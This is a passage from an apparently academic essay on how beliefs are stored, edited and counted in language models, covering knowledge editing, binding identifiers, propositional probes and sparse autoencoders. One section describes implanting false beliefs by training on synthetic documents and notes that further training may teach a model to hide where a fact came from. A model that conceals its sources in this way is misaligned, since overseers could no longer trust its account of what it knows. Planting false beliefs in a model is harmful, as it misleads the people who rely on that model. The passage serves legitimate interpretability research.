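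Edited models answered at least 86.8% of questions about aliases correctly in every combination of model and method. They usually did much worse on logical consequences, including symmetric relations. ROME's score on GPT-J was 53.8% for edits to randomly chosen subjects and only 5.5% for popular ones. The overlap of keys predicts roughly this pattern. The logical questions also cover other rules, for example that a new mother means new aunts, so the scores don't measure reversal alone. But Wang and Sun cite 2024 work by Jun-Yu Ma and colleagues that tested reversal specifically and found that edits didn't carry over to the reversed statements.

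Cohen and colleagues based the alias scores only on edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. This excluded names under which the model couldn't already recall the fact, and RedirectQA suggests that there are many of these. The high scores show that when a model can recall a fact under two names, an edit under one usually changes the answer under the other. This is decent evidence that those names share a record, but the scores don't cover the excluded names.

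Later scores on the same benchmark vary widely. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, report alias scores of 0.53 on GPT2-XL and 0.73 on LLaMA2-7B for ROME, and 0.22 and 0.79 for MEMIT. Only 55% of MEMIT's edits took hold on GPT2-XL, which may explain much of its low score there. Cohen and colleagues got their best results by stating the new fact in the prompt, but Cao and colleagues did this in a different way and got alias scores of only 0.01 and 0.05. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns against comparing such scores when each covers a different set of successful edits. In its own tests, these sets ranged from 18 to 99 edits.

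If editing one fact also changes the model's answer about another, that doesn't prove the two were one belief, either. Baser and colleagues measured how similar the activations for two facts were at a single layer, then edited one fact and recorded how much the model's predictions about the other changed. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between similarity and the size of the change ranged from about 0.70 to 0.92. Many of the pairs were unrelated in meaning. An edit to a political fact could change an answer about music, which isn't enough to show that the two facts were one belief. If an edit to a fact about Tom's marriage changes the model's answer about Mary's, a researcher has to compare that change with the effect on unrelated facts whose activations are just as similar to those of the edited fact.

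### Implanting a belief with documents

Researchers can also train a model on many invented documents that take a false fact for granted, instead of rewriting one layer. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not* with false claims, including that people normally bake cakes at 450°F. They had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and academic papers in which this was true, then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

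The model relied on the higher temperature even in distantly related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It usually kept to the false fact when another model argued against it or when it was told that it had just learned something false. AlphaEdit, a recent locate-and-edit method, did poorly on nearly every test. Prompts written to convince a model of the fact made it use the fact in its reasoning, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged.

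Even training on documents didn't always produce one consistent state. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true. A probe trained specifically to find them picked out all but the most plausible, though it may have responded to quirks of the documents rather than to disbelief.

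Training on documents also gives weak evidence about whether two statements express one belief. Thousands of varied documents may change two beliefs at once, whereas a ROME edit may be too narrow to change all of one. If some documents mention Tom's wife and others mention Mary's husband, the model could learn each separately, and its consistent answers would not show whether it has one record or two. Slocum and colleagues mainly tested a fact's consequences, not its reversal or the use of aliases. To test for a single belief with this method, a researcher would have to leave one order, or one name, out of every document and then ask the model about it.

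Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, make the distinction between facts in the weights and facts in the prompt less clear. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document started with its fact in a special tag. Then they put a new fact in the tag and asked the model about it. On simple questions, the original 8-billion-parameter model treated the new fact as its own knowledge 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When they decoded the model's activations into words, terms like "false" and "wrong" appeared no more often than for true facts.

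The belief held up less well under pushback than one implanted by training on that fact alone. Sutradhar and Roger also caution that further training that penalised the model for mentioning the tag may have taught it to hide where the fact came from. But the result undermines a simple rule that facts in the prompt produce only temporary, shallow states. Their comparison also found another kind of spillover, in which models that had a single false fact implanted through documents became worse at telling real things from invented ones. This mostly didn't happen to the model with the tag.

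### Crude tools

When an edit fails to spread, the model may have had two beliefs, or the editing tool may have damaged one. If the reversed fact had a separate record that the edit never reached, the model should keep giving its old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each of several models, across all their tests. With ROME, the models gave their old answer in only 20 to 27% of the failures. In the rest, they declined to answer or produced something wrong or irrelevant, which looks more like damage than a second belief left untouched.

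Cao and colleagues found other signs that edits don't simply rewrite a stored record. After a successful edit, some parts of the network promoted the new answer while others suppressed the old one, so the old fact may still have been there. On LLaMA2-7B, ROME scored 1.00 on the edited facts, but 0.03 and 0.41 on two tests that cast doubt on them. Such an edit may leave the answer to the reversed question unchanged because it never changed the model's belief about Tom's wife.

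The objection therefore holds against most conclusions from ROME and similar methods. It doesn't apply to the original reversal curse, because Berglund and colleagues used ordinary training, which is how models acquire nearly all their beliefs. If a model learns "Tom's wife is Mary" this way, but gives Tom no more probability than a random name when asked for Mary's husband, it has a state for the original statement but not for the reverse. It remains uncertain how a model stores a marriage that it has read about in both orders and can describe starting from either spouse.

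As a control, the researcher can edit the marriage starting from Tom and, in a fresh copy of the model, starting from Mary. If each edit works for its own question and affects the answer to the other no more than it affects unrelated facts, the model more likely has two records than one. She can also try her tool on Wang and Sun's networks with one embedding per concept, where ordinary training in one direction is known to change the answer in the other. If an edit with her tool doesn't do the same, the tool is too crude to show that any other model has two beliefs.

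## Separating a thing from the way it is presented inside a network

Facts in a prompt are easier to study than facts in the weights. The researcher chooses what the text says and which names it uses, and she can record and change the activations that carry whatever the model takes from it. She can therefore investigate whether the network has one vehicle for a thing and another for the way the text presents it, which editing tools are too crude to show. If it does, Frege's distinction between a name's referent and its mode of presentation might correspond to parts of the network that researchers can change separately.

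### Keeping Alice in Paris and Bob in Tokyo

Suppose a prompt says that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Tokyo. To capture this, a model has to represent who lives in which city as well as the people and cities, because a prompt that put Alice in Tokyo and Bob in Paris would involve the same people and cities.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this with binding identifiers, which are vectors that mark items as belonging together. The activation for each item is roughly the sum of a vector for the word and a vector for the pair:

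$$Z_{\text{Alice}} = f(\text{Alice}) + b_1 \qquad Z_{\text{Paris}} = g(\text{Paris}) + c_1$$

$$Z_{\text{Bob}} = f(\text{Bob}) + b_2 \qquad Z_{\text{Tokyo}} = g(\text{Tokyo}) + c_2$$

To answer where Bob lives, the model retrieves the city whose identifier matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference $b_2 - b_1$ because they couldn't read off $b_1$ or $b_2$ directly. They averaged the activations of first-named and second-named people separately over many prompts, then subtracted the first average from the second, so that the parts specific to individual names cancelled out. Adding this difference to Alice's activation and subtracting it from Bob's swaps their identifiers.

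The prompts identified each person's city only by its country, as in "Alice lives in the capital city of France", and asked for the city, so the model had to combine a fact from the prompt with one from its weights. LLaMA 30B normally got at least 99% of these questions right. After the researchers swapped the people's identifiers, its answers matched the text at most 1% of the time, because it put each person in the other's city. Swapping the countries' identifiers had almost the same effect. Swapping both left accuracy at 97% or more, as we would expect if the two changes cancel. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

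An identifier seems to carry little information about what it marks. In a test with three people, identifiers taken from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the questions about capitals, compared with 88% for identifiers from the same task and 33% for guessing. In *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, a talk on sense and reference in language models, Paperno (2026) likens identifiers to the file cards that the linguist Irene Heim used for the things a text introduces. A file card is supposed to gather information as it arrives, but *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that when a text moves objects between boxes, models don't consistently hold the overall contents of the boxes in their activations.

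### Decoding whole propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding to read entire propositions out of a model. They began with ordinary probes for names, countries, foods and jobs. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", these probes find two names and two jobs. To decide who has which job, the method compares activations using only the directions that carry binding information:

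$$d(s,t) = Z_s^{\top}\, U S^2 U^{\top} Z_t$$

The columns of $U$ are those directions, and $S$ weights them by importance. For each job, the method picks the name with the highest $d$, producing entries such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

To find the directions, the team moved the identifiers of two pairs to their midpoint, so the model could no longer reliably match each name to its attribute. They then calculated which small changes to the representations of a name and an attribute, made together, would restore the right answer. Fifty directions out of 5,120 were enough to restore it.

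The team tested the probes on Tulu-2-13B, using passages that each contained six facts about two people. The probes recovered all six facts from 97% of simple passages, 55% of passages rewritten as stories and 26% of Spanish translations. When the team began the simple passages with "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers were fully correct for only 7% of them, but the probes still recovered all six facts from 98%. A lie detector would look for this kind of mismatch between the probes' results and the model's answers.

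Chalmers counts this as existing work on propositional interpretability, and the output is in effect a very small thought log. It can record only three relations and values from fixed lists, such as 16 countries. It also lists each fact under a name. If a passage used two names for one woman and both had the same identifier, the method would assign each fact to whichever name scored higher. Labeling facts by identifier instead would avoid this.

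There is some evidence that different expressions for one person do share an identifier. Feng and colleagues continued a passage about Greg and Laura by saying what "the former" and "the latter" liked to eat. Each phrase had the same binding vector as the person it referred to, whichever phrase came first. This was only a visual check of two passages, and the same measure did not clearly distinguish the second person from the third in a passage about three. "The former" is also not much like "Clemens", because a reader has to work out who "the former" refers to in order to understand it, but can easily take Clemens for somebody new.

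### Several routes to one fact

Early work suggested that identifiers record the order of the pairs, so that a model asked about Bob retrieves the second city. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order alone doesn't explain models' answers in longer texts. They gave models the sentence "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. They then replaced the final token's activation with the one from another run, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was what Ann loves. The model should answer "jam" if the copied activation encoded "the second pair", "ale" if it encoded "Ann", and "pie" if it pointed directly to the word "pie".

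The models used order, the name in the question, and a direct pointer to the answer. In lists of 20 groups with three items each, order controlled the answers near the beginning and end, but it accounted for only about 20% of those in the middle, where the models relied more on the other two. This pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

Looking up a fact by name matters for Frege cases. Suppose one line in the middle of a long list says that Twain smoked cigars, and the question asks about Clemens. A model that searches the list for "Clemens" will find no match unless it has already connected the two names. We should therefore expect models to fail more often when the question uses an alias for a name in the middle of the list than for one at either end. This study didn't test that, because its questions always repeated a word from the text.

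A network can also have two representations of the same fact about the same person. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters in turn. While the model processed one character's description, its activations also carried the previous character's trait, in a largely separate set of directions. The model used this second representation to work out who came after whom and whether neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. It didn't use the second representation to answer questions such as whether anyone in the story was tall, although a probe could decode the answer from it. Decoding both a thing and a way of presenting it therefore doesn't show what the model uses them for, so the better experiments also include interventions.

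### Left or right

In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) ran an experiment in which they could change a scene and its description separately. The scenes contained two or three coloured shapes in a row or column. Some questions were about left and right, such as whether a red circle is to the left or right of a blue square, and others were about above and below. In this example, the circle is the target, whose position the model has to give, and the square is the reference, which that position is relative to.

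They presented the scenes in three ways:

- A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, received a picture.
- The same model received a written description of the scene.
- The language model that developers had used to build it received the same description.

Suppose a model is asked where a circle is relative to a square. The correct answer reverses if we keep the question and swap the shapes' positions, or if we keep the scene and ask where the square is relative to the circle. A model that understands the relation should answer correctly before and after each change.

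Models often got one question right and its partner wrong. Given photographs, one LLaVA model answered 88.9% of the original questions correctly, but it got both answers right in only 81.0% of pairs with exchanged roles and 78.3% of pairs with exchanged positions. Some language models scored 50% on the simple scenes by nearly always answering "left" or "above", and got no pairs right.

### Computing the two directions

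For the experiments inside the network, Song and colleagues used LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the language models underlying them. They wanted a vector for being on the left that was the same for circles and squares. Let $h$ be the activation for a mention of an object, $\mu_\rho$ the average activation for objects of its type $\rho$, such as red circles, and $\pi$ its position. The position identifier is the average of what is left after subtracting the type:

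$$\mathrm{ID}_\pi = \mathbb{E}\,[\,h - \mu_\rho \mid \text{position } \pi\,]$$

Suppose an activation contains only two numbers, and a red circle gives $(4,1)$ on the left and $(4,3)$ on the right. Subtracting the average of the two, $(4,2)$, leaves $\mathrm{ID}_{\text{left}} = (0,-1)$ and $\mathrm{ID}_{\text{right}} = (0,1)$. A blue square that gives $(9,1)$ on the left and $(9,3)$ on the right leaves the same two vectors. To make the model treat the circle on the left as being on the right, we add $\mathrm{ID}_{\text{right}} - \mathrm{ID}_{\text{left}} = (0,2)$ to $(4,1)$ and get $(4,3)$.

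The role direction comes from comparing an object's activation as target with its activation as reference. In most questions the target also comes first, so a simple comparison would mix up role with word order. Song and colleagues therefore used a second wording, such as "Relative to the green triangle, is the blue square on the left or right?", which puts the reference first. If $r$ is the effect of being the target and $o$ the effect of coming first, and the effects add, the usual wording gives a difference of $r + o$ and the other gives $r - o$. Their average is

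$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(r+o)+(r-o)\big] = r$$

### What steering changed

Song and colleagues then exchanged the position identifiers of the two objects named in the question, leaving the picture or description as it was. The table shows how often the model switched to the answer that would be right if the objects had traded places, at the layer where this worked best:

| Input | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
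|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Description, vision-language model | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
| Description, language model alone | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

The effect was strongest in the middle layers. Random vectors of the same length, identifiers with shuffled labels and directions at right angles to the relevant one changed far fewer answers. The identifiers also depend on the scene. When the team replaced all the activations for a picture with those from the scene with the positions swapped, the position information at the names in the question shifted, and 51 to 69% of answers flipped.

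To test the role direction, the team weakened it by subtracting it from the target and adding it to the reference. This reduced the model's preference for the correct answer more than changes of the same size in other directions did, and stronger changes reduced it further.

Strengthening the role direction made models more consistent. The team computed the direction from the artificial scenes, fixed its strength, and then applied it to questions about photographs and descriptions of them. The share of role-reversed pairs with both answers right rose in all nine combinations of model and input, and the gain was clearly larger than chance in eight. Pixtral gained most when it received descriptions. Its consistency rose from 57.8 to 65.7% under exchanged roles and from 54.7 to 64.1% under exchanged positions, but it still got at least one answer wrong in about a third of these pairs. The vision-language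 version of LLaVA gained 2.7 points on exchanged roles when it received descriptions, but its accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

### Whether this is Frege's distinction

In the talk, Paperno interprets these results as an example of Frege's distinction between sense and reference inside a network. Paperno treats the position identifier as a property of the referent because it changes with the scene but not with the roles, and the role direction as part of the sense because it changes with the question but not with the scene. Since researchers can decode and steer the two separately, Paperno concludes that they have tested Frege's claim that sense and reference are separable.

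A position identifier is not a vehicle for the circle itself, because position is a property of the circle. When the circle moves, its position identifier changes but the referent stays the same. In the Russellian pair ⟨the circle, being on the left⟩, position therefore belongs in the second place. A vehicle for the referent would have to stay the same when the circle moves and when the text describes it differently. Binding identifiers are a better candidate for such a vehicle.

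The role direction isn't a mode of presentation either, because "the red circle" presents its object by colour and shape whether that object is the target or the reference. The average for red circles seems to be the part of the activation closest to a Fregean sense, and Song and colleagues subtract it at the start. Paperno makes the weaker claim that role is a component of the sense, but role belongs more to the comparison as a whole than to how the question picks out the circle.

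The experiment also contains no Frege case. If a model outputs both that the circle is left of the square and that the square is left of the circle, it has made a mistake about their relation, but it need not have two unconnected representations of the circle.

The flipped answers are also ambiguous. If the model compares the target's position, $p_t$, with the reference's, $p_r$, its answer depends on the sign of $p_t - p_r$. Swapping either the positions or the roles reverses that sign, so a flipped answer doesn't by itself show which changed. The team probably changed the positions, given how it computed the position identifiers. Asking "Where is the red circle?" would be a useful check, because the answer should change only if the positions did.

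It would be even better to show that each change leaves the other kind of information intact, which researchers call a double dissociation. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) includes such a test for things and the settings in which facts about them hold. In Song and colleagues' experiment, some of the separation is automatic because the scene comes before the question and these models process text from left to right. Activations for the scene therefore can't depend on the roles the question assigns. The important finding is the separation at the names in the question.

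The results support only the narrower conclusion that some models represent where a thing is and what part it plays in a question along different directions, and use both. The experiment covers four spatial relations in three small models, and larger models may work differently. Bogdan and Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could handle sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", which put two bindings on one token, while several older models struggled.

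On Rhee's account, a model's way of referring to Paris is spread over many activations that overlap with those for other things, so Rhee would not expect to find a single vehicle for a referent. Position identifiers can't settle whether this is right, because they aren't vehicles for referents.

### Which comes first

If a network represents a referent and a sense separately, it might settle one before the other. Classical programs for generating descriptions started with the object, chose enough of its properties to distinguish it from its neighbours, and then produced words. Paperno contrasts this order with two other possibilities for language models. A model might produce a likely description and refer to whatever fits it, or it might settle the referent and the description together.

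Paperno proposes an experiment in which a model completes "The blue square is to the right of" and the answer always refers to the same red circle. In some scenes "the circle" is enough to identify it, while in others a second circle makes "the red circle" necessary. The researcher would compare the earliest layer from which she can decode the position of the object the model is about to describe with the layer where the probabilities of "red" and "circle" begin to differ between the two kinds of scene.

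Paperno points out that this only works if the extra circle changes models' outputs. The design may also favour the referent, because the scene and the unfinished sentence already determine which object the model should describe. A probe might also find position in an earlier layer only because position is easier to decode. Paperno therefore suggests also transplanting activations between scenes, which would show when the model starts to use the information.

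### The same experiment with names

A version for Twain and Clemens would have to vary the person and the name independently, as Song and colleagues varied positions and shapes. Suppose, again with invented names, that Ada Holm keeps bees and another novelist, Ines Marsh, keeps goats. In half the prompts, Holm publishes as R. Pell, and in the other half, Marsh does. Each prompt ends with a question about what Pell keeps.

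The name "Pell" is the same in both sets of prompts, so the average difference between its activations in the two sets gives a direction for the person. Comparing the activations for "Pell" and "Holm" when both names refer to Holm gives a direction for the name. Steering along the person direction from Holm to Marsh should change the answer from bees to goats, but leave answers about the name unchanged, such as whether it includes an initial. Steering along the name direction should change the answers about the name and leave the answer about bees unchanged. The researcher should use many people and names, and estimate the directions on some and test them on others, as *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) does for binding identifiers.

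She would also need real Frege cases. Some prompts could leave out the statement that Holm is Pell and give clues instead, such as that Holm wrote *The Salt Road* and that Pell is its only author. The two names should share an identifier when the model makes the connection and have different ones when it doesn't, even though they always refer to one woman. An identifier that behaved this way would follow what the model treats as one thing, so it would be closer to a mental file than to a referent.

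Where the clue appears also matters. If the text reveals the identity at the end, the activations for earlier mentions of Pell can't change, because the model processes text from left to right. The model can only make the connection in later mentions or when it looks up the answer. So within a prompt, it can't merge two files by rewriting the old entries, but can at most link them or start a new one.

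Even a clear result would apply only to facts in the prompt. A model learns about Twain from thousands of separate training texts, rather than from a single list of pairs that identifiers could mark. To extend the experiment to lasting beliefs, the researcher would have to train the model on facts about Holm, Marsh and their pen names. She could then test whether the directions she found using prompts also control which facts the model recalls from its weights.

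## Counting belief-like states

Suppose a model accepts that Mark Twain piloted steamboats, smoked cigars and grew up in Missouri, but accepts only the last two facts when he is called "Samuel Clemens". How many beliefs does it have about the man?

The model has three beliefs if we count by referent, because it ascribes three properties to one man. It has five if we count by file, provided that each name leads to its own file, because each belief is then a pair of a file and a property. If the model also believes that Twain is Clemens, the count by file rises to six. We can't easily add this last belief to the count by referent, because it ascribes to the man the property of being himself, and so does "Twain is Twain", which the model presumably already believed.

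Counting by inferential role can give a total that matches none of these. Leave the identity aside, and suppose a researcher finds that the two cigar states differ by 0.06 in their effects on other answers, the two Missouri states differ by 0.14, and every other pair differs by at least 0.40. I.e. the figures, which are invented, avoid the problem that matching isn't always transitive. The total still depends on the threshold:

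| Threshold | States that match | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 5 |
| 0.10 | The two about cigars | 4 |
| 0.20 | The two about cigars, and the two about Missouri | 3 |

The model is the same in every row, and all of these totals leave out anything it could infer from the facts it accepts.

### Beliefs without end

A model that believes that Twain is Clemens and that Twain piloted steamboats could infer that Clemens piloted steamboats. If we count that conclusion as a belief before the model has drawn it, it is hard to know where to stop. Anyone who believes that Twain piloted steamboats arguably also believes that he piloted steamboats or kept bees, and we could replace "kept bees" with anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of someone who thinks there are eight planets, who also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine,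 fewer than ten, and so on without end.

Nobody stores all of these separately, so philosophers distinguish explicit beliefs from implicit ones. A belief is explicit if the thinker stores a representation with that content in the right way, and implicit if the content isn't stored but follows quickly from something that is. The belief that there are eight planets is explicit, and the rest are implicit. A researcher who counts only explicit beliefs gets a finite number.

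A researcher can't identify a model's explicit beliefs by logic alone. The belief that Twain piloted steamboats and smoked cigars entails each of its two parts, and the parts together entail the combined belief. A model could store either the combined belief or the two separate ones and draw the same conclusions, so the researcher has to look at what the network stores.

To count implicit beliefs as well, a researcher needs a rule for how quickly the model must derive them. She can limit how many tokens of reasoning it may write before it answers. In the two-hop experiments, models that had learned two facts separately could combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but not when they had to answer immediately. Such a model would implicitly believe that Clemens piloted steamboats if she allowed it fifty tokens, for example, but not if she allowed it none, so the total depends on the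 limit she chooses.

Some apparent beliefs fit neither category. The encyclopedia gives Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program that nearly always tries to get its queen out early. No line of its code contains this instruction or quickly implies it. The tendency comes from many strategies working together. Most philosophers wouldn't say the program believes it should get its queen out early, but a language model could have tendencies of this kind that look much more like beliefs.

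Others think beliefs are stored more like a map than a list of sentences. Moving a mountain north on a map also changes its distance from the coast and the direction of the path to it, without any further inference. A finite map can represent endless facts. But it isn't obvious how to count the beliefs in it, because nothing divides it into sentences.

### Counting only what is active

Another remedy is to count only occurrent beliefs, the ones in use at the moment, which gives a manageable number. But in an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute even when she isn't thinking about it. At such times, this count would include none of her beliefs about birds. It would also leave out the lasting beliefs about Twain, which an auditor most wants to know.

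Even active states are hard to count in a network, because one activation vector can carry information about many things. The propositional probes that recovered six facts from a short passage tested for only three relations. Six matched the number of facts the experimenters had put into the passage, but the model may also have represented many others.

### Counting answers

A researcher can avoid these difficulties by fixing a set of questions and counting the statements the model accepts. The count is then finite and at least roughly repeatable, but it misses anything the questions don't cover. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) raises this objection to benchmarks and examines an alternative in which the next questions come from the model's own answers.

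Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made the largest count of this kind in *GPTKB v1.5*. They asked GPT-4.1 for statements about a thing, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, and then asked about the things those statements mentioned. This produced 100 million statements and cost about $14,000. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) reports that the statements describe 6 million things, which is about 17 statements per thing.

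Asking the model to estimate its own knowledge can't replace counting the statements extracted from it. The audit reports that GPT-4.1, when asked, answered that it probably knew more about Chinese entities than Canadian ones, but the ratio in the extracted statements was 3.29 to 1 in favor of Canadian entities.

*GPTKB Studio* (2026) presents a tool that lets anyone run such an extraction, and warns that the result is a lower bound on what a model holds and is affected by the wording of the prompts. The tool also has to match names to things, because it produces a disambiguated knowledge base. It would list three facts about Twain if "Twain" and "Clemens" shared an entry, and five if they had separate entries. A count of 100 million therefore depends on millions of such decisions, and anyone comparing two models this way should check that the same rule produced both totals.

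### The argument that networks have no separate beliefs

Counting explicit beliefs makes sense only if a network stores them as separate items. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that some networks don't store beliefs this way.

1. We ordinarily take beliefs to be separate states with contents, which can cause thoughts and actions one at a time.
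2. In some networks, every weight helps to store many propositions, and information about each proposition is scattered across the network.
3. No part of such a network represents a single proposition and can be active while the others are idle.
4. Such a network therefore contains nothing that we could identify with beliefs as we ordinarily understand them.
5. If human memory works like such a network, people have no beliefs.

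They call the first premise propositional modularity, and support it with everyday cases. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one he used.

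For the second and third premises, they built Network A, which had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output. They trained it to judge ten true sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". All of the sentences affected the output through the same four hidden units. They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Network B differed from Network A in many small ways throughout the network, whereas adding a sentence to a list would only add a line.

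Beliefs are also hard to count in a system like Network A. It accepted "Cats have legs", a sentence it was not trained on, and rejected "Cats have scales". We could say it has ten beliefs about what is true, or eleven, or as many as there are sentences it would accept, and nothing in its 68 connection weights favors one of these counts over the others.

Ramsey and colleagues considered two candidates for the network's beliefs. The first is the pattern that a sentence such as "Dogs have fur" produces in the hidden units. This pattern disappears when the next sentence arrives, whereas people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials for years without thinking about it. The network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern is a better candidate, but Ramsey and colleagues object that this disposition depends on the same weights as all the network's other dispositions, so it can't be active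 while the others are idle.

Its authors stress that the argument is conditional, and they didn't claim that human memory works like Network A. The argument also applies only to networks that compete with ordinary psychology as accounts of thinking. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) points out that someone who believes thought is governed by rules can treat a network as the machinery that carries it out. On that reading, a network could have beliefs stored across many weights, just as a computer can have files stored across many transistors.

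Others would reject the first premise. If beliefs are patterns in how a system is disposed to behave, as Schwitzgebel holds, then Clouseau can believe that the hotel is closed no matter how his brain is structured.

### What interventions say about it

The step from the second premise to the third is the weakest. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the addresses could still erase that sentence and leave the rest intact. Ramsey and colleagues discuss this example and concede that a hidden separate encoding of this kind would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics need a reason to expect one.

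Researchers can look for a separate belief-like state by changing a network and checking what else changes. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tested whether changing one belief in a model also changes the beliefs it entails and leaves unrelated ones alone. This is close to testing whether a model can lose one belief without losing others. An edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome passed a rough version of this test, but edits can also spread to unrelated facts, so the separation is far from complete.

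Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how a model might store facts. In their account, a model has features for concepts, such as Michael Jordan and basketball player, and learns a fact by connecting them. Researchers might be able to change that connection more or less on its own, even if it runs through weights that also serve other facts.

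This evidence counts against the strong form of the third premise. Ramsey and colleagues wrote that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether one proposition played a role in Network A's answer. The question does make sense for current models, because an experiment can answer it, at least roughly. But the evidence doesn't establish that every belief has its own part of the network, and the edits that work best may not act where the fact was stored. Separateness seems to be a matter of degree, which makes it harder to get an exact count.

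A closer test would copy the Clouseau example. Researchers could teach a model that the hotel is closed and that the train isn't running, check that it concludes that the butler is lying, and then disable each fact separately and both together. If the model stops drawing the conclusion only when the fact about the train is disabled, it was relying on that fact. If it still draws the conclusion with either fact disabled, but not with both disabled, the result is ambiguous. It may have used both facts, or used one and fallen back on the other. Beckmann and Queloz emphasize that models often have several mechanisms working in parallel, so ambiguous results may be common. Researchers would then have to trace what was active in the model before they disabled anything.

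### Why features are the wrong thing to count

It is tempting to count features instead, since sparse autoencoders produce them in definite numbers. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders on the activations of a small model with one layer. An autoencoder approximates each activation vector $x$ as a sum of directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

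Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active it is on this input, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training optimizes the autoencoder to reconstruct $x$ accurately while keeping total activation low, so most of the $f_i$ are zero for any one input.

The features that researchers find this way usually stand for concepts. The best-known example responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, across languages and in pictures. When researchers amplified it, the model answered a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself", so the feature clearly affects what the model does. But "the Golden Gate Bridge" can't be the content of a belief, because it isn't true or false.

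Propositions combine concepts, so we can infer little about how many propositions a model accepts from the number of concepts it represents. A model with 30 features, ten for people and 20 for properties, could represent 200 simple propositions about who has which property. It might accept all of them or none.

The number of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder, which the researcher chooses before training it. Bricken and colleagues used sizes from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512 neurons. As the size grows, one feature is often replaced by several more specific ones, an effect they call feature splitting. A feature for bridges, for example, might become separate features for suspension bridges, railway bridges and bridges in San Francisco. This raises the count without adding concepts to the model, which hasn't changed.

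Even a fixed set of features can leave a choice. Suppose that $d_1=(1,0)$ stands for novelists, $d_2=(0,1)$ for river pilots and $d_3=(1,1)$ for novelists who were river pilots. Then

$$(2,1) = 2d_1 + d_2 = d_1 + d_3$$

Both sums are exact and use two features. Once we scale $d_3$ to length one, total activation is 3 for the first sum and 2.41 for the second, so the second has the lower penalty. We can't infer from the lower penalty whether the model treats novelist-pilots as a single kind.

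### Whether two training runs find the same features

If features were items in the network waiting for someone to find them, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. To check, researchers train the second from a different random start, or seed, and compare directions. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses a common measure, which finds each feature's nearest match in the other autoencoder and averages the similarities. With $m$ features in the first,

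$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\, \cos(d_i, d'_j)$$

where $\cos$ is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

Suppose three features have best-match similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. Their average is 0.75, which three fairly good matches could also produce. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore also counts shared features. It pairs features from the two sets one to one, so that no feature is matched twice, and counts a pair as shared if its similarity is above 0.7. In this example, two features are shared, but only one would be with a threshold of 0.92.

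Standard autoencoders often do badly on such tests. *Aligned Training* says they converge on "qualitatively different dictionaries", and reports that changing the training method made two runs agree much more closely in Gemma 2 2B. It also warns that an earlier method seemed stable only because both runs started from the same point.

Feature stability also depends on the amount of training and the number of features allowed to be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), stability rose with more training data when 64 or 128 features could be active, but stayed near zero when 256 could. The paper also showed that researchers can use a single run to guess which features will recur in another. A ranking based on six statistics from one run placed a recurring feature above a non-recurring one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a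 ranking based on how often each feature was active.

Some features do reflect what the model has learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with others trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. A large share of features recurred across seeds with the trained model, but a far smaller share did with the random one. The paper also cautions that people can find plausible explanations for features that don't recur, so an interpretable feature isn't necessarily stable.

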